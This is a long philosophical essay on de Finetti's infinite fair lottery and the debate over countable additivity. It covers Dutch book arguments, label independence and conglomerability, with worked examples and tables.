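# De Finetti's infinite fair lottery and the dispute over countable additivity

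## The lottery and de Finetti's case for giving every ticket probability zero

De Finetti's lottery is a thought experiment in the philosophy of probability. It has one ticket for every positive integer, exactly one ticket wins, and every ticket has the same probability of winning. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985) used it to argue against countable additivity, a rule of standard probability theory. Under finite additivity, the probability that one of finitely many mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Countable additivity extends this rule to infinitely many such events, provided they can be listed as first, second, third and so on.

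Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 book put probability on this basis, and twenty years later mathematicians took it for granted, as Bingham (2010) recounts in *Finite Additivity Versus Countable Additivity*. De Finetti never accepted it. He thought of a probability as a credence, one person's degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, so he judged any rule of probability by whether a person who breaks it is being irrational. The lottery looks like a case where a sensible person would break countable additivity.

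### Why each ticket gets zero

If each ticket had probability 1/1000, the first 1,001 tickets would have a total probability of 1.001, but no probability can exceed 1. The same problem arises for any positive real number ε. Some whole number N is larger than 1/ε, and N tickets with probability ε each would have a total probability greater than 1. The lottery has infinitely many tickets, so it always contains N of them. If the tickets' probabilities are equal real numbers, each must therefore be zero.

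But some ticket is certain to win, so the tickets together have probability 1. Under countable additivity, their total probability should be 0 + 0 + 0 + ..., which is 0.

Philosophers often present this as a dilemma. Bartha (2004), in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, points out that the infinite sum is 0 if every ticket has probability zero and diverges if every ticket has the same positive probability. This is correct, but it can suggest that someone who gives up countable additivity may then go back and choose a tiny positive number. They can't. Finite additivity alone excludes every positive real number, after finitely many tickets, and the zero that remains is what countable additivity can't accommodate. (Some philosophers leave the real numbers and give each ticket an infinitesimal chance, positive but smaller than every positive real.)

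The geometric lottery, by comparison, satisfies countable additivity. Ticket n has probability 1/2^n, so ticket 1 has probability 1/2, ticket 2 has 1/4, and ticket 3 has 1/8. The probabilities of all the tickets sum to 1, but the lottery is far from fair, since ticket 1 is 512 times as probable as ticket 10.

Picking a random point between 0 and 1 also gives each point probability zero, but this doesn't conflict with countable additivity. Kerkvliet and Meester (2014) explain the difference in *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers*. Countable additivity gives probability zero to any set of points that can be listed, but the points of an interval can't be, so the interval from 0 to 1/2 can still have probability 1/2. Every set of integers can be listed, so once each ticket has probability zero, countable additivity gives probability zero to every set of tickets, including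 the set of all of them.

### What finite additivity leaves in place

Even if every ticket has probability zero, infinite sets of tickets can still have different probabilities.

The usual way to assign a probability to a set of tickets is to find what fraction of the first n tickets belongs to it and let n grow. If the fraction approaches a limit, mathematicians call that limit the set's natural density, and one can use it as the set's probability. A single ticket makes up 1/n of the first n, which shrinks to 0 as n grows, so its density is 0. Every finite set also has density 0, as do some infinite sets, such as the primes. The even tickets have density 1/2, the multiples of four 1/4, and the whole lottery 1.

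But some sets of tickets have no density. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* gives the example of tickets whose numbers have an odd number of digits. They make up about 9% of the first 99 tickets, 91% of the first 999 and 9% of the first 9,999, and the fraction never settles on a limit. De Finetti wanted every set to have a probability. He called credences coherent if no finite set of bets at matching prices is certain to lose you money, and he proved that coherent credences about some events can be extended coherently to any larger class of events. *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity* (Regazzini 2012) applies this theorem to the counting method and obtains a finitely additive probability on all sets of tickets, with each ticket at 0 and the whole set at 1.

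There are many such extensions, and they disagree about the sets that have no density. Proving that even one exists requires some version of the axiom of choice, the principle that one may pick a member from each of infinitely many sets without a rule for picking. Kerkvliet and Meester require, roughly, that a fair draw stay fair when one thins out the tickets in a regular way, and they show that this condition fixes the probability of many sets without a density. Their formula in effect weights ticket n by 1/n, so each block of numbers with a given number of digits carries about the same weight, and the tickets with an odd number of digits get probability 1/2.

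Giving every ticket the same probability doesn't force the even tickets to have a total probability of 1/2. Someone could be certain that an even ticket will win and apply the counting method only to the even tickets, and every single ticket, odd or even, would still have probability zero. Getting 1/2 requires a further condition of uniformity, and Schirokauer and Kadane compare three in *Uniform Distributions on the Natural Numbers*. The strictest is that a set's probability equals its natural density whenever it has one. A looser condition is that moving every ticket in a set up by one place leaves the set's probability unchanged. The loosest is that, for every m, the tickets with the same remainder on division by m have a total probability of 1/m. All three conditions give the even tickets 1/2, and all three use the order of the integers.

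### De Finetti's argument

The case for such credences rests on symmetry. Someone who knows only that one ticket will win has no information that distinguishes ticket 7 from ticket 7,000,000, and so has no reason to think either more likely to win.

Countable additivity forbids this person to treat the tickets alike. If the probabilities of infinitely many tickets sum to 1, the sum converges, so some finite set of tickets must have at least 99% of the total. In the geometric lottery, the first seven tickets are enough. A flatter distribution could spread the 99% evenly over the first trillion tickets, but the infinitely many others would then share the remaining 1%. De Finetti found it strange that a formal axiom should do this. A rule of coherence ought to govern how a person's credences fit together, but this one compels the person to put almost all their credence on a finite set of tickets,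 "perhaps chosen arbitrarily", whether or not they have any reason to.

Any rule excludes some credences. Finite additivity rules out giving each of ten tickets a probability of 1/5, but it still allows equal credences of 1/10. Only when the number of tickets is infinite does countable additivity exclude every equal assignment.

De Finetti had reached this view by the end of 1929. According to Regazzini, he had noticed that he and other probabilists were taking limits in their proofs without having shown that probabilities behave as the limits require. The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet responded to his first paper on the matter, published in 1930. Fréchet agreed that countable additivity doesn't follow from finite additivity, but proposed to adopt it by definition anyway and to say that some events have no determinate probability, as mathematicians had already done with length and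 area. De Finetti replied that "probability" has a meaning before anyone defines it. If infinitely many events each have probability zero, it is a real question whether it is practically impossible that any of them happens, and we can't settle it by convention. He claimed to have a proof of finite additivity from coherence, but knew of no such proof for countable additivity.

The symmetry argument does not need to show that an ignorant person is *required* to treat all tickets alike. Jon Williamson argued in 1999 that such a requirement is too strong, and Bartha finds him convincing: a person who prefers low numbers for no particular reason is not thereby irrational. De Finetti needs only one rational person to be *permitted* to hold the fair credences, because countable additivity is then not a condition of rationality. Its defenders have to show that nobody may hold those credences, which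 Williamson himself tried to do with an argument from betting.

### Kelly's worry about science

The philosopher Kevin Kelly saw the same bias outside lotteries. In a 1996 book, he imagined an inquirer, Sextus, who receives an endless series of reports, each a 1 or a 0, and considers the hypothesis that every report will be a 1. If the hypothesis is false, the first 0 arrives at report 1, or report 2, or report 3, and so on. Countable additivity makes Sextus assign most of the probability that the hypothesis is false to cases where the first 0 arrives within some finite initial stretch of reports. He therefore has to believe that if the hypothesis is false, he will probably find out fairly soon.

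Suppose Sextus gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that every report will be 1, and spreads the other half over the possible places of the first 0 in geometric proportions (1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on). After ten reports of 1, his credence in the hypothesis is 1024/1025. If he instead spreads the other half as in the fair lottery, with zero on each place, ten reports of 1 eliminate only possibilities that already had probability zero. His credence stays at 1/2, and would still be 1/2 after ten million such reports. The well-known theorems on which repeated success drives a Bayesian towards a true generalisation therefore depend on countable additivity, and Kelly thought the rule deserved hard scrutiny for that reason.

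Bartha replies that Sextus's situation differs from the lottery because one ticket is sure to win the lottery, whereas Sextus doesn't know that a 0 will ever appear. The possibilities also differ from one another, since "the first 0 comes at report 100" implies ninety-nine 1s beforehand, while "the first 0 comes at report 2" implies only one. Symmetry between the reports supports only the claim that a 1 is as probable at one place as at another. For all Sextus knows, someone is tossing a coin and reporting heads as 1, has secretly held a fair infinite lottery and is marking the winning ticket with a 0, or is just writing down 1s forever. Spreading the probability of the first 0 evenly over the reports amounts to ruling out the possibility that they come from coin tosses.

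That seems right about the symmetry, and Kelly conceded that the bias is harmless when one knows the reports to be independent trials of the same kind. But Bartha allows that Sextus *could* adopt the even spread, and denies only that the situation justifies it. Kelly's complaint was that an axiom forbids the even spread in advance. Bartha's reply gives a reason not to adopt it here, but doesn't show that it is incoherent.

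### Could anything draw the ticket?

A more practical objection is that no such lottery could take place. The philosopher of science Stephen Spielman admitted in 1977 that he had no idea how anyone would select an integer fairly, and Colin Howson and Peter Urbach wrote in 1993 that any actual process would be "biased toward the 'front end'" of the integers. Norton's *How to Build an Infinite Lottery Machine* (2017) describes a scheme of Spielman's that shows the problem. Someone tosses a coin repeatedly, reads the results as the digits of a binary number, and after each toss flips a second coin to decide whether to stop. The number has at most n digits with probability 1 − 1/2^n, so it is almost certainly below 2^100, although all but finitely many integers are above that.

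Other designs fail for different reasons. Infinitely many balls in an urn would have to move at unlimited speeds to mix properly. Norton also considers a flea that hops along a row of N cells, with its chances of stopping set so that it ends up in each cell with probability 1/N. At cell n, its chance of hopping on is (N − n)/(N − n + 1). As N grows without limit, that chance approaches 1 at every cell, so in the limit the flea never stops.

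The most instructive failed design for an infinite lottery machine is a pointer spun on a dial, which can stop at any angle, with no part of the dial favoured. The rational angles can be listed, so one could number them 1, 2, 3, ... and use them as tickets. But the pointer lands on a rational angle with probability zero, so the machine practically never gives a result. Norton (2019), in *How NOT to Build an Infinite Lottery Machine*, tries to fix this by attaching a set of irrational angles to each rational one, so that the sets together cover the dial and each is a rotation of every other. Each spin then picks a ticket fairly. However, the sets exist only by the axiom of choice, and because nobody can specify which angles belong to which set, nobody can tell which ticket won.

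The calculation that the simple pointer succeeds with probability zero adds up infinitely many zeros, a step that a follower of de Finetti needn't accept. Norton replies that dropping countable additivity doesn't help with the repaired machine, since its sets are still just as impossible to specify. He thinks the difficulty affects only machines made from ordinary randomisers such as coins and dials. A quantum particle with an exactly known momentum is spread evenly over all of space, so if one divides a line through space into equal numbered intervals, finding the particle in one of them would serve as a fair draw.

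De Finetti probably doesn't need any of this. As Williamson pointed out, the objection concerns physical chance, not credence. Bartha illustrates the difference with two coins that look the same, one landing heads with chance 0.9 and the other tails with chance 0.9. If you pick one without knowing which, your credence in heads should be 0.5, even though you know the chance of heads is not 0.5. Likewise, suppose every possible mechanism for drawing a ticket is biased. For each mechanism that favours ticket 3 over ticket 8, another favours 8 over 3 to the same degree, so someone who has no idea which mechanism is in use has no reason to think ticket 3 more likely than ticket 8.

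Bartha rightly doesn't claim that this wins the argument. The coin example works because there are only two coins, and one can average over them. With infinitely many biased mechanisms, the average is fair only if the weights on the mechanisms also break countable additivity, because averaging countably additive probabilities with countably additive weights gives another countably additive probability, which can't be fair. So anyone who rejects even-handedness between tickets can also reject it between mechanisms. The coin example does show that known bias in the device doesn't by itself oblige anyone to have biased credences.

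### What "fair" means when the tickets can be reordered

So far, a fair lottery has meant one in which each individual ticket has the same probability. People usually also expect that renumbering the tickets makes no difference. This holds in a finite lottery, just as one could rearrange the numbers on a roulette wheel without making it less fair. In 1989, Storrs McCall and D. M. Armstrong imagined God drawing the winning integer and asked whether one should prefer to hold all the multiples of six or all the multiples of three. Judged by density, the multiples of three are twice as likely to include the winner. But one can pair the two sets off exactly, 6 with 3, 12 with 6, 18 with 9 and so on, so renumbering the tickets could turn one set into the other.

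Bartha develops this into a paradox that he credits to Norton. In numerical order, tickets 1, 5, 9, ... are every fourth ticket, so the probability that one of them wins is 1/4. The same tickets can be rearranged so that 1, 5, 9, ... fill the odd places, 3, 7, 11, ... fill places 2, 6, 10, ..., and the even tickets fill places 4, 8, 12, .... The new row begins 1, 3, 5, 2, 9, 7, 13, 4, 17, 11. It contains every ticket exactly once, but counting along it gives a probability of 1/2 that one of tickets 1, 5, 9, ... wins.

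| Tickets | Probability in the old order | Places in the new order | Probability in the new order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 9, ... | 1/4 | 1, 3, 5, ... | 1/2 |
| 3, 7, 11, ... | 1/4 | 2, 6, 10, ... | 1/4 |
| 2, 4, 6, ... | 1/2 | 4, 8, 12, ... | 1/4 |

Nothing about the draw has changed. If order is irrelevant, the tickets 1, 5, 9, ... have probability 1/4 and also 1/2.

Norton concludes that the chances in an infinite fair lottery cannot be probabilities. In *Infinite Lottery Machines*, a chapter of his *The Material Theory of Induction*, he defines a fair draw by label independence: every truth that bears on the chances stays true however one permutes the labels. Divide the tickets into four sets, each containing every fourth ticket. A permutation can exchange any two of these sets, so all four have the same chance, x. Another permutation can exchange the first set with the other three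 combined, since both are infinite lists, so x is also the chance of the three combined. If chances add, x = 3x, so x is 0. The four sets together then have chance 0, but they make up the entire lottery, which should have probability 1. This argument uses only finite additivity, so Norton gives that up along with countable additivity. In his replacement, two sets have the same chance whenever they have equally many members and equally many non-members. The even tickets, the primes and the multiples of 47,198 therefore all have the same chance.

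Bartha gives up label independence instead. He allows two kinds of relabelling to preserve probability, shifting all the tickets along by a fixed number and rearranging finitely many of them, together with combinations of the two. He proves that these never lead to contradiction. Unrestricted relabelling does so at once, because the odd tickets consist of 1, 5, 9, ... and 3, 7, 11, ..., and a permutation can carry the odd tickets onto either part, which makes them both as probable as each part and twice as probable. He adds that reordering already matters in a case nobody finds paradoxical. Take the points from 0 to 1, squeeze the lower half into the lowest quarter and stretch the rest to fill the gap. A set with probability 1/2 now occupies an interval with probability 1/4, and no one infers that a uniform distribution on the interval is impossible. (Bartha is not simply defending de Finetti.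 He keeps the judgement that any two tickets are equally likely but declines to give a single ticket any probability, even zero.)

Norton thinks this changes the problem, because counting along either row favours some sets by the standard of the other, so a machine that respects one row isn't choosing without favour. The analogy with the interval is also weaker than it looks, since the points of a line lie at certain distances from one another, whereas the number on a lottery ticket may be only its name. Norton mentions an example from cosmology. Some theories of the early universe predict infinitely many "pocket universes", and physicists have not been able to settle on probabilities over them because there is no given order in which to count them. On the other hand, Norton's definition of fairness gives up a lot, because his chances can't distinguish the multiples of six from the multiples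 of three, although whoever holds the threes wins every time the sixes win and other times besides.

None of this supports countable additivity. A countably additive probability is also finitely additive, so if Norton is right, it fails along with de Finetti's. Reordering the tickets also leaves the probability of each single ticket at zero, although the 1/2 for the even tickets does depend on the order. The harder problem for de Finetti is his reason for treating the tickets alike. If tickets 7 and 8 are equally probable because no information favours one over the other, it is hard to see why the same reasoning shouldn't make the set of tickets 1, 5, 9, ... as probable as the set of all the rest, and applying it to such sets leads to a contradiction.

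## Dutch book arguments for countable additivity

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person finds acceptable individually but that together lose her money whatever happens. If the set may be infinite, there is a simple Dutch book against anyone who gives every ticket in the fair lottery a credence of 0. A person's betting quotient for an event is the price, as a fraction of the prize, at which she regards a bet on it as fair and is equally willing to buy or sell it. If her betting quotient for each ticket is 0, she is willing to sell, for $0, a bet that pays $1 if that ticket wins. If she sells such a bet on every ticket, she collects nothing and must pay $1, because some ticket wins.

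No finite part of this set is a Dutch book. If she sells bets on only the first million tickets, she loses $1 when one of those tickets wins and nothing otherwise, and she gives the loss probability zero. Her credences are therefore coherent in de Finetti's sense, which covers only finite sets of bets. Defenders of countable additivity think infinite sets should count too.

### Williamson's theorem

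Their argument extends one that de Finetti accepted. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, imagines a bookmaker who prices two contracts at one ounce of gold each. One pays a pound of gold if the horse Stewball wins, and the other pays a pound if Molly wins. He prices a third contract, which pays a pound if either horse wins, at four ounces. A customer can buy the first two contracts from him for two ounces and sell him the third for four. She is then two ounces ahead whatever happens in the race, because any later payments cancel out. The bookmaker can rule out such losses only if his prices obey finite additivity.

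According to Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ernest Adams proved a theorem of this kind for countable additivity in 1962, and Jon Williamson's 1999 argument is a simplified version. Williamson considers a partition, a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, such as the possible outcomes of the lottery. A bettor states her betting quotient for each ticket, and her opponent then chooses the prize for each bet and whether she buys or sells the bet. The theorem is that he can make a Dutch book against her if and only if at least one quotient is negative or the quotients don't sum to 1.

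In *Why Countable Additivity?*, Easwaran goes through the proof. If one of the agent's betting quotients is negative, she will pay somebody to take a bet that can only cost her more. If the quotients sum to less than 1, the opponent buys a $1 bet on every ticket from her, so she collects less than $1 in total and pays $1 on the winner. If they sum to more than 1, the quotients for some finite group of tickets already do. The opponent sells her a $1 bet on each ticket in that group, and she pays more than $1 for bets that can return at most $1.

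If the quotients sum to exactly 1, the total she pays is a weighted average of the prizes, with the quotients as weights (a bet she sells counts as a negative prize). At least one prize must be as large as the average, and if that ticket wins, she gets back at least what she paid. In the geometric lottery, if she sells a $1 bet on every ticket, she collects 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, which adds up to $1. She pays out $1 on the winning ticket, so she breaks even.

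Williamson's one restriction is that the prices of all the bets, added up without regard to who pays whom, must come to a finite amount. Otherwise the bettor might spend an infinite sum on some bets and receive an infinite sum for others, which would leave no definite balance. The book against the fair lottery meets this condition because every price in it is zero.

Nobody can place and settle infinitely many bets, so the loss is "purely theoretical", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* puts it. But the argument need not depend on an actual loss. Skyrms follows Frank Ramsey, whose 1926 paper introduced Dutch books, in treating the cunning bettor as a dramatic device that exposes an inconsistency. The bookmaker has put two prices on the same payoff, since the two separate contracts together pay exactly what the joint contract pays. Skyrms remarks in passing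 that this reasoning works just as well for countable additivity. A set of $1 bets on all the tickets is sure to pay $1, so it is worth $1, but the separate prices add up to $0.

### De Finetti's charge of circularity

De Finetti replied that the argument begs the question. Colin Howson, who had endorsed the Dutch book argument in his 1993 book with Peter Urbach, defended de Finetti's reply in 2008. In Howson's reconstruction, the argument needs the premise that infinitely many bets that are each fair are also fair together. Without that premise, the total loss doesn't count against a person who has only judged the bets one at a time. Howson's view of the lottery changed again in *Beyond finite additivity* (2024), on grounds other than betting.

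That premise amounts to countable additivity. Suppose she sells a $1 bet on each ticket in some set, such as the even ones. She collects the sum of her quotients for those tickets and pays $1 if one of them wins. The package is fair if and only if that sum equals her quotient for "an even ticket wins", so assuming that all such packages are fair means assuming that her quotients always add up in this way.

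This also answers the charge that she puts two prices on one thing. She can value a package containing a $1 bet on each ticket at $1, however one describes it. The other value, zero, comes from adding up infinitely many separate prices, and she doesn't accept that way of pricing it.

De Finetti's argument for finite additivity has a premise of the same kind, which gives defenders of the Dutch book a good reply. His argument uses three bets, and assumes that someone who finds each of them fair should find them fair together. The general assumption, which Hájek calls the package principle, is that the value of a collection of bets is the sum of their separate values. This can fail even for two bets. If neither prize alone would buy a bus ticket but the two together would, then each is nearly worthless by itself to someone who needs to get home, while the pair is worth a lot. Skyrms deals with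 such cases by measuring prizes in utility instead of money, so that the payoffs add. But that the *values* of the bets also add is still a premise, and for bets on incompatible events it is equivalent to finite additivity in the same way. The charge of circularity should therefore defeat the finite argument if it defeats the infinite one.

De Finetti can still treat the finite and infinite cases differently, but he needs another reason. If any two fair bets are fair together, adding bets one at a time shows that any finite number are fair together. This process never reaches an infinite set, so the infinite package principle is an additional assumption. Hájek considers it "especially problematic", and Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne hold that a perfectly rational person can be open to an infinite Dutch book. De Finetti can consistently accept the finite principle without the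 infinite one, although this doesn't show that the infinite one is false.

### Strictly favourable bets

Another objection to Williamson's theorem is that it proves too much. Easwaran points out that the proof does not require the possibilities to be countable, so it applies equally to a point picked at random between 0 and 1. A person who gives every point probability zero will sell, for nothing, a bet on each point that pays $1 if that point is picked, and she is then certain to owe $1. If this makes her irrational, then so is anyone who holds a uniform distribution on an interval, which hardly anyone is prepared to give up. De Finetti's followers infer that the argument gives no good reason to stop at countable additivity, and that one should reject the argument altogether.

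Easwaran answers them with a suggestion Skyrms made in 1992. Someone who sells a bet on ticket 7 for nothing can't gain by it and might lose $1. Even if she assigns that loss probability zero, she has no reason to agree to the sale. Skyrms therefore assumes only that people accept bets at prices strictly better than fair. In a finite Dutch book, this weaker assumption makes almost no difference, as Skyrms (1993) notes, because the opponent can add a small premium to each bet and keep the total of the premiums below his guaranteed profit.

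Suppose an agent gives each ticket in the fair lottery probability zero, and a bookie buys from her, for every ticket, a bet that pays $1 if that ticket wins. He pays 1/3^i dollars for the bet on ticket i, which is about 33 cents for ticket 1, 11 cents for ticket 2 and 4 cents for ticket 3. The premiums shrink because infinitely many equal premiums would have an infinite total. Every sale is strictly favourable by her own credences, because she receives money for a risk she gives probability zero. But the premiums total 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + ... = 1/2, so she collects 50 cents, pays $1 on the winning ticket and is certain to lose 50 cents.

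The opponent can't do this with the points of an interval. If the premiums had a finite total, only finitely many could exceed a cent, only finitely many could exceed a tenth of a cent, and so on, so one could list all the points that carry a premium. Since one can't list the points of an interval, premiums on all of them would cost him an infinite amount. Easwaran proves that no other choice of prizes helps. With strictly favourable bets, the argument therefore supports countable additivity but no stronger form of additivity.

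That seems to me a complete answer to the objection about intervals.

 It leaves de Finetti's own objection where it was, because the argument now needs the premise that infinitely many *favourable* bets are favourable together.

### McGee's book against a fair coin

In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee gave a case where that premise fails even for someone whose credences are countably additive. Lopez-Wild (2026) writes out the bets in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*. They depend on when a fair coin first lands tails. As in the geometric lottery, this happens on toss n with probability 1/2^n. Bet 1 wins £3 if the first toss is tails and loses £1 if it is heads. Each later bet loses an amount equal to the previous bet's prize (plus £1 for bet 2) if the previous bet wins, but wins a larger prize if the first tails comes one toss later.

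| First tails | Probability | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Bet 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 1/2 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 2 | 1/4 | −1 | +12 | −12 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 3 | 1/8 | −1 | 0 | +32 | −32 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 4 | 1/16 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +80 | −80 | −1 |

Every bet has an expectation of £1. In bet 2, for example, a 1/2 chance of losing £4 costs £2 on average, and a 1/4 chance of winning £12 is worth £3. Yet anyone who takes all the bets loses £1 whichever toss is the first to land tails. If tails never comes, bet 1 still loses £1 and the others pay nothing.

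Richard Pettigrew concluded in a 2020 book that an infinite Dutch book is no sign of irrationality, because one can be made even against someone who believes that a fair coin is fair, and that belief can hardly be irrational. He also concluded that no argument of this type can support countable additivity. A Dutch book counts in favour of a rule only if following the rule offers some protection. As Hájek observes, the fact that people who break a rule will eventually die is no reason to follow it, since people who follow it will die too.

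Williamson's restriction excludes McGee's book on a technicality. If the book is split into simple bets on where the first tails comes, the £12 prize costs £3, the £32 prize costs £4, and the prices add up to an infinite amount. But the restriction was meant to ensure a definite balance, and McGee's book always has one, because at most three of the bets require any payment if the parties settle up after the first tails. A defender of the Dutch book argument therefore needs a better reason to exclude McGee's book.

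### Which infinite books should count

Lopez-Wild looks for that reason in the expectations. After n of McGee's bets, the expectation of the running total is £n, but the expectation of the complete set is −£1. Lopez-Wild argues that no one can plan rationally when the expectations of the finite stages don't approach the expectation of the whole, so he would admit an infinite set of bets only if they do. Mathematicians similarly kept infinite sums even though some, such as 1 + 2 + 3 + ..., have no finite value. He maintains that among the admissible sets there is a Dutch book against everyone who violates countable additivity and none against anyone who obeys it. A sure loss is a mark of irrationality when other credences would have avoided it, but no credences avoid the loss from McGee's bets.

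Lopez-Wild builds on a theorem in unpublished lecture notes from 2003 by the statistician David Freedman. Freedman allows an infinite set of bets only if it has a uniform bound, a fixed amount that the running total of gains or losses never exceeds, at any stage and whatever happens. McGee's Dutch book has no such bound, and after ten bets you could be £11,263 ahead. Freedman's theorem is that if all infinite sets of fair bets with a uniform bound are acceptable, there is a Dutch book against anyone whose credences aren't countably additive. Lopez-Wild uses the dominated convergence theorem to show that if the running totals have a uniform bound, their expectations approach the expectation of the whole set of bets.

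But that theorem assumes countable additivity, and it fails for the fair lottery. Suppose someone who believes the lottery is fair sells $1 bets on tickets 1 to n for nothing. She gives probability zero to having to pay, so her expectation is $0 for every finite n, but her expectation for the complete set is −$1. The sequence 0, 0, 0, ... doesn't approach −1, so this book fails Lopez-Wild's test, as McGee's does. With Skyrms's premiums, her expectation rises towards 50 cents as n grows, but for the complete set it is −50 cents.

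Each strictly favourable bet she accepts raises her expectation, so it never falls below the positive value it had after the first bet. But a set of bets that is certain to lose can't have a positive expectation. The test therefore excludes every infinite Dutch book of strictly favourable bets, whoever the victim is. A book of merely fair bets can pass. Suppose that, for each ticket i, she gives away a bet that pays 1/i dollars if i wins. She is certain to lose something, but she gives probability zero to losing as much as any fixed positive amount, so her expectation is 0 throughout. Calculating the expectations from countably additive credences instead of hers would require assuming that hers are wrong.

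Freedman's bound, however, distinguishes the two books. In the book against the fair lottery, the running total is always $0 or −$1, while in McGee's it is unbounded. Countably additive credences are safe from every book of fair bets with a uniform bound, but the fair-lottery credences are not. Pettigrew's argument from McGee's example doesn't remove this difference.

Whether it shows irrationality is less clear. Lopez-Wild defends limits on the payoffs by pointing out that real bettors have finite funds, but real bettors can't make infinitely many bets either. De Finetti can also repeat his objection, since the packages that made the premise equivalent to countable additivity contained only $1 bets and had a uniform bound. If someone offered the believer in the fair lottery the whole book as a single contract, she would see that it meant paying $1 for nothing, and refuse.

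### Comparing tickets without pricing them

Bartha accepts that the Dutch book rules out a credence of 0 in each ticket, and he tries to avoid the book by giving single tickets no probability at all. Any positive betting quotient for a single ticket is too high, and 0 is too low, because a bet at 0 would cost nothing and might pay. If a person names no price for ticket 7, her opponent can't hold her to one. She may still have a quotient of 1/2 for the even-numbered tickets.

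She can also compare tickets directly, using what Bartha calls a relative betting quotient. If hers is 1 for tickets 7 and 8, she considers it fair to receive a sum if ticket 7 wins and pay the same sum if ticket 8 wins, with no payment otherwise. If she thought ticket 8 twice as likely as ticket 7, she would want to receive twice as much if ticket 7 won as she would pay if ticket 8 won. Such comparisons make sense even between events of probability zero. For example, Bartha might say that he is half as likely to be on the dark side of the moon one second from now as to be on the moon at all.

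Relative quotients add up for finitely many tickets, so tickets 7 and 8 together are twice as likely as ticket 9. Relative quotients have no upper limit, unlike ordinary ones. The quotients of all the tickets relative to ticket 9 sum to 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which has no finite value, and "some ticket wins" has no quotient relative to ticket 9. On this account the lottery doesn't violate countable additivity, because single tickets have no probabilities for the rule to apply to. When the parts and the whole all have relative quotients, Bartha uses an infinite Dutch book to show that the quotients of the parts must add up to the quotient of the whole.

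This protects her from losing money by selling bets on single tickets, but not from losing it on an infinite book of comparisons. A bookmaker can pair each ticket from 2 upwards with the ticket whose number is half as large, rounded down. For each pair, he offers to pay her $1 if the higher-numbered ticket wins, in return for $1 from her if the lower-numbered one wins. She considers each bet fair. If ticket 5 wins, she receives $1 from the bet that pairs 5 with 2 but pays $2 on the bets that pair 10 and 11 with 5, so she loses $1 overall. She also loses $1 if any other ticket wins, except ticket 1, which loses her $2. Her running total always stays between −$2 and $1, so the book satisfies Freedman's bound. The bookmaker could even add small, shrinking premiums that make each bet strictly favourable to her and still leave her with a certain loss.

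Bartha could reply that infinitely many fair bets need not be fair together. But de Finetti gave the same reply, and if it is a good one, Bartha no longer has a Dutch book argument against giving each ticket probability zero.

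## Objections that do not depend on bets

The mathematician Lester Dubins sent de Finetti an example that makes trouble for the fair lottery without using any bets. A fair coin decides which of two lotteries takes place. Lottery F is the fair lottery, in which every ticket has probability 0. Lottery G is the geometric lottery, in which ticket n has probability 1/2^n. You don't see the coin, but you hear the winning number, n, and have to judge which lottery produced it. By Bayes's theorem,

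P(G given n) = (1/2 × 1/2^n) / (1/2 × 1/2^n + 1/2 × 0) = 1.

You become certain of G whichever number is drawn. You can work this out before the draw, so you already know that you will be certain of G, although your present credence in it is 1/2. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld called this "reasoning to a foregone conclusion".

This does not happen if F is a fair lottery with finitely many tickets. With N tickets, the probability of F after you hear n is 2^n/(N + 2^n). If N is a million, numbers up to 19 favour G and numbers from 20 upwards favour F. The number at which the evidence switches to F grows with N, and with infinitely many tickets every number favours G.

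Less precise evidence can still favour F. If you learn only that the number is above 10, your credence in F rises to 1024/1025, because such a number has probability 1 under F and 1/1024 under G. If you then learn that the number is 4,817, your credence in F drops to 0.

### Conglomerability

Conglomerability requires that if a claim's probability lies within certain bounds given each member of a partition, its unconditional probability lies within them too. Dubins's example violates this condition because the probability of F is 0 given each possible number but 1/2 unconditionally.

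This couldn't happen with finitely many possible numbers. The probability of F would then be an average of its probabilities given each number, weighted by how probable each number is, and an average can't lie outside the range of its values. In Dubins's example, the number n has probability 1/2^(n+1), and these weights add up to only 1/2, so the other half of the probability isn't assigned to any particular number.

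According to *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (2015), de Finetti knew of failures of conglomerability from the start and gave two examples in his 1930 paper. Howson reports a 1984 theorem by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane that, under quite general conditions, every probability that is finitely but not countably additive and takes infinitely many values fails to be conglomerable in some countable partition. Countably additive probabilities are conglomerable in every countable partition. The problem also arises in statistical practice. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) mentions Hill's rule, on which the next observation is equally likely to fall into any of the gaps between earlier ones, as a method that can violate conglomerability.

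Requiring rational credences to be conglomerable would make them countably additive, but the requirement also causes trouble for countably additive probabilities when the partition is uncountable. Suppose someone picks a point uniformly from the surface of a globe. The probability that it lies within 45 degrees of the equator is about 0.71. If you learn which meridian the point is on, symmetry suggests that it is equally likely to be anywhere along that meridian, which makes the probability 1/2. The same reasoning applies to every meridian, so you know before learning which one it is that your probability will change to 1/2. De Finetti cited this puzzle, known as the Borel paradox, as a case of non-conglomerability. Mathematicians usually avoid it by giving more weight to the part of each meridian near the equator, but then the probabilities along a great circle depend on whether one treats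 it as a meridian or as an equator.

So a defender of countable additivity can't just demand conglomerability for every partition. She needs a reason to demand it specifically for countable partitions, or some other reason to reject F.

### De Finetti's reply and Howson's two answers

De Finetti thought that the infinite always brings such surprises, and that they are "paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them". This view has some merit. People were once surprised that there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. Dubins's credences also don't contradict each other, and they satisfy finite additivity and Bayes's theorem.

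Howson finds the reply disingenuous. De Finetti explained P(F given n) as the probability you would give F if you thought you were about to learn n and nothing else. In the example, you are certain that you will learn some n, and for every n that probability is 0, so it is hard to see what the 1/2 still means. Howson quotes Jos Uffink's remark that if you are certain beforehand to revise a probability downward, it was too high to start with. De Finetti warned that his explanation was only a preliminary guide, but he gave no other that would make the 1/2 easier to understand.

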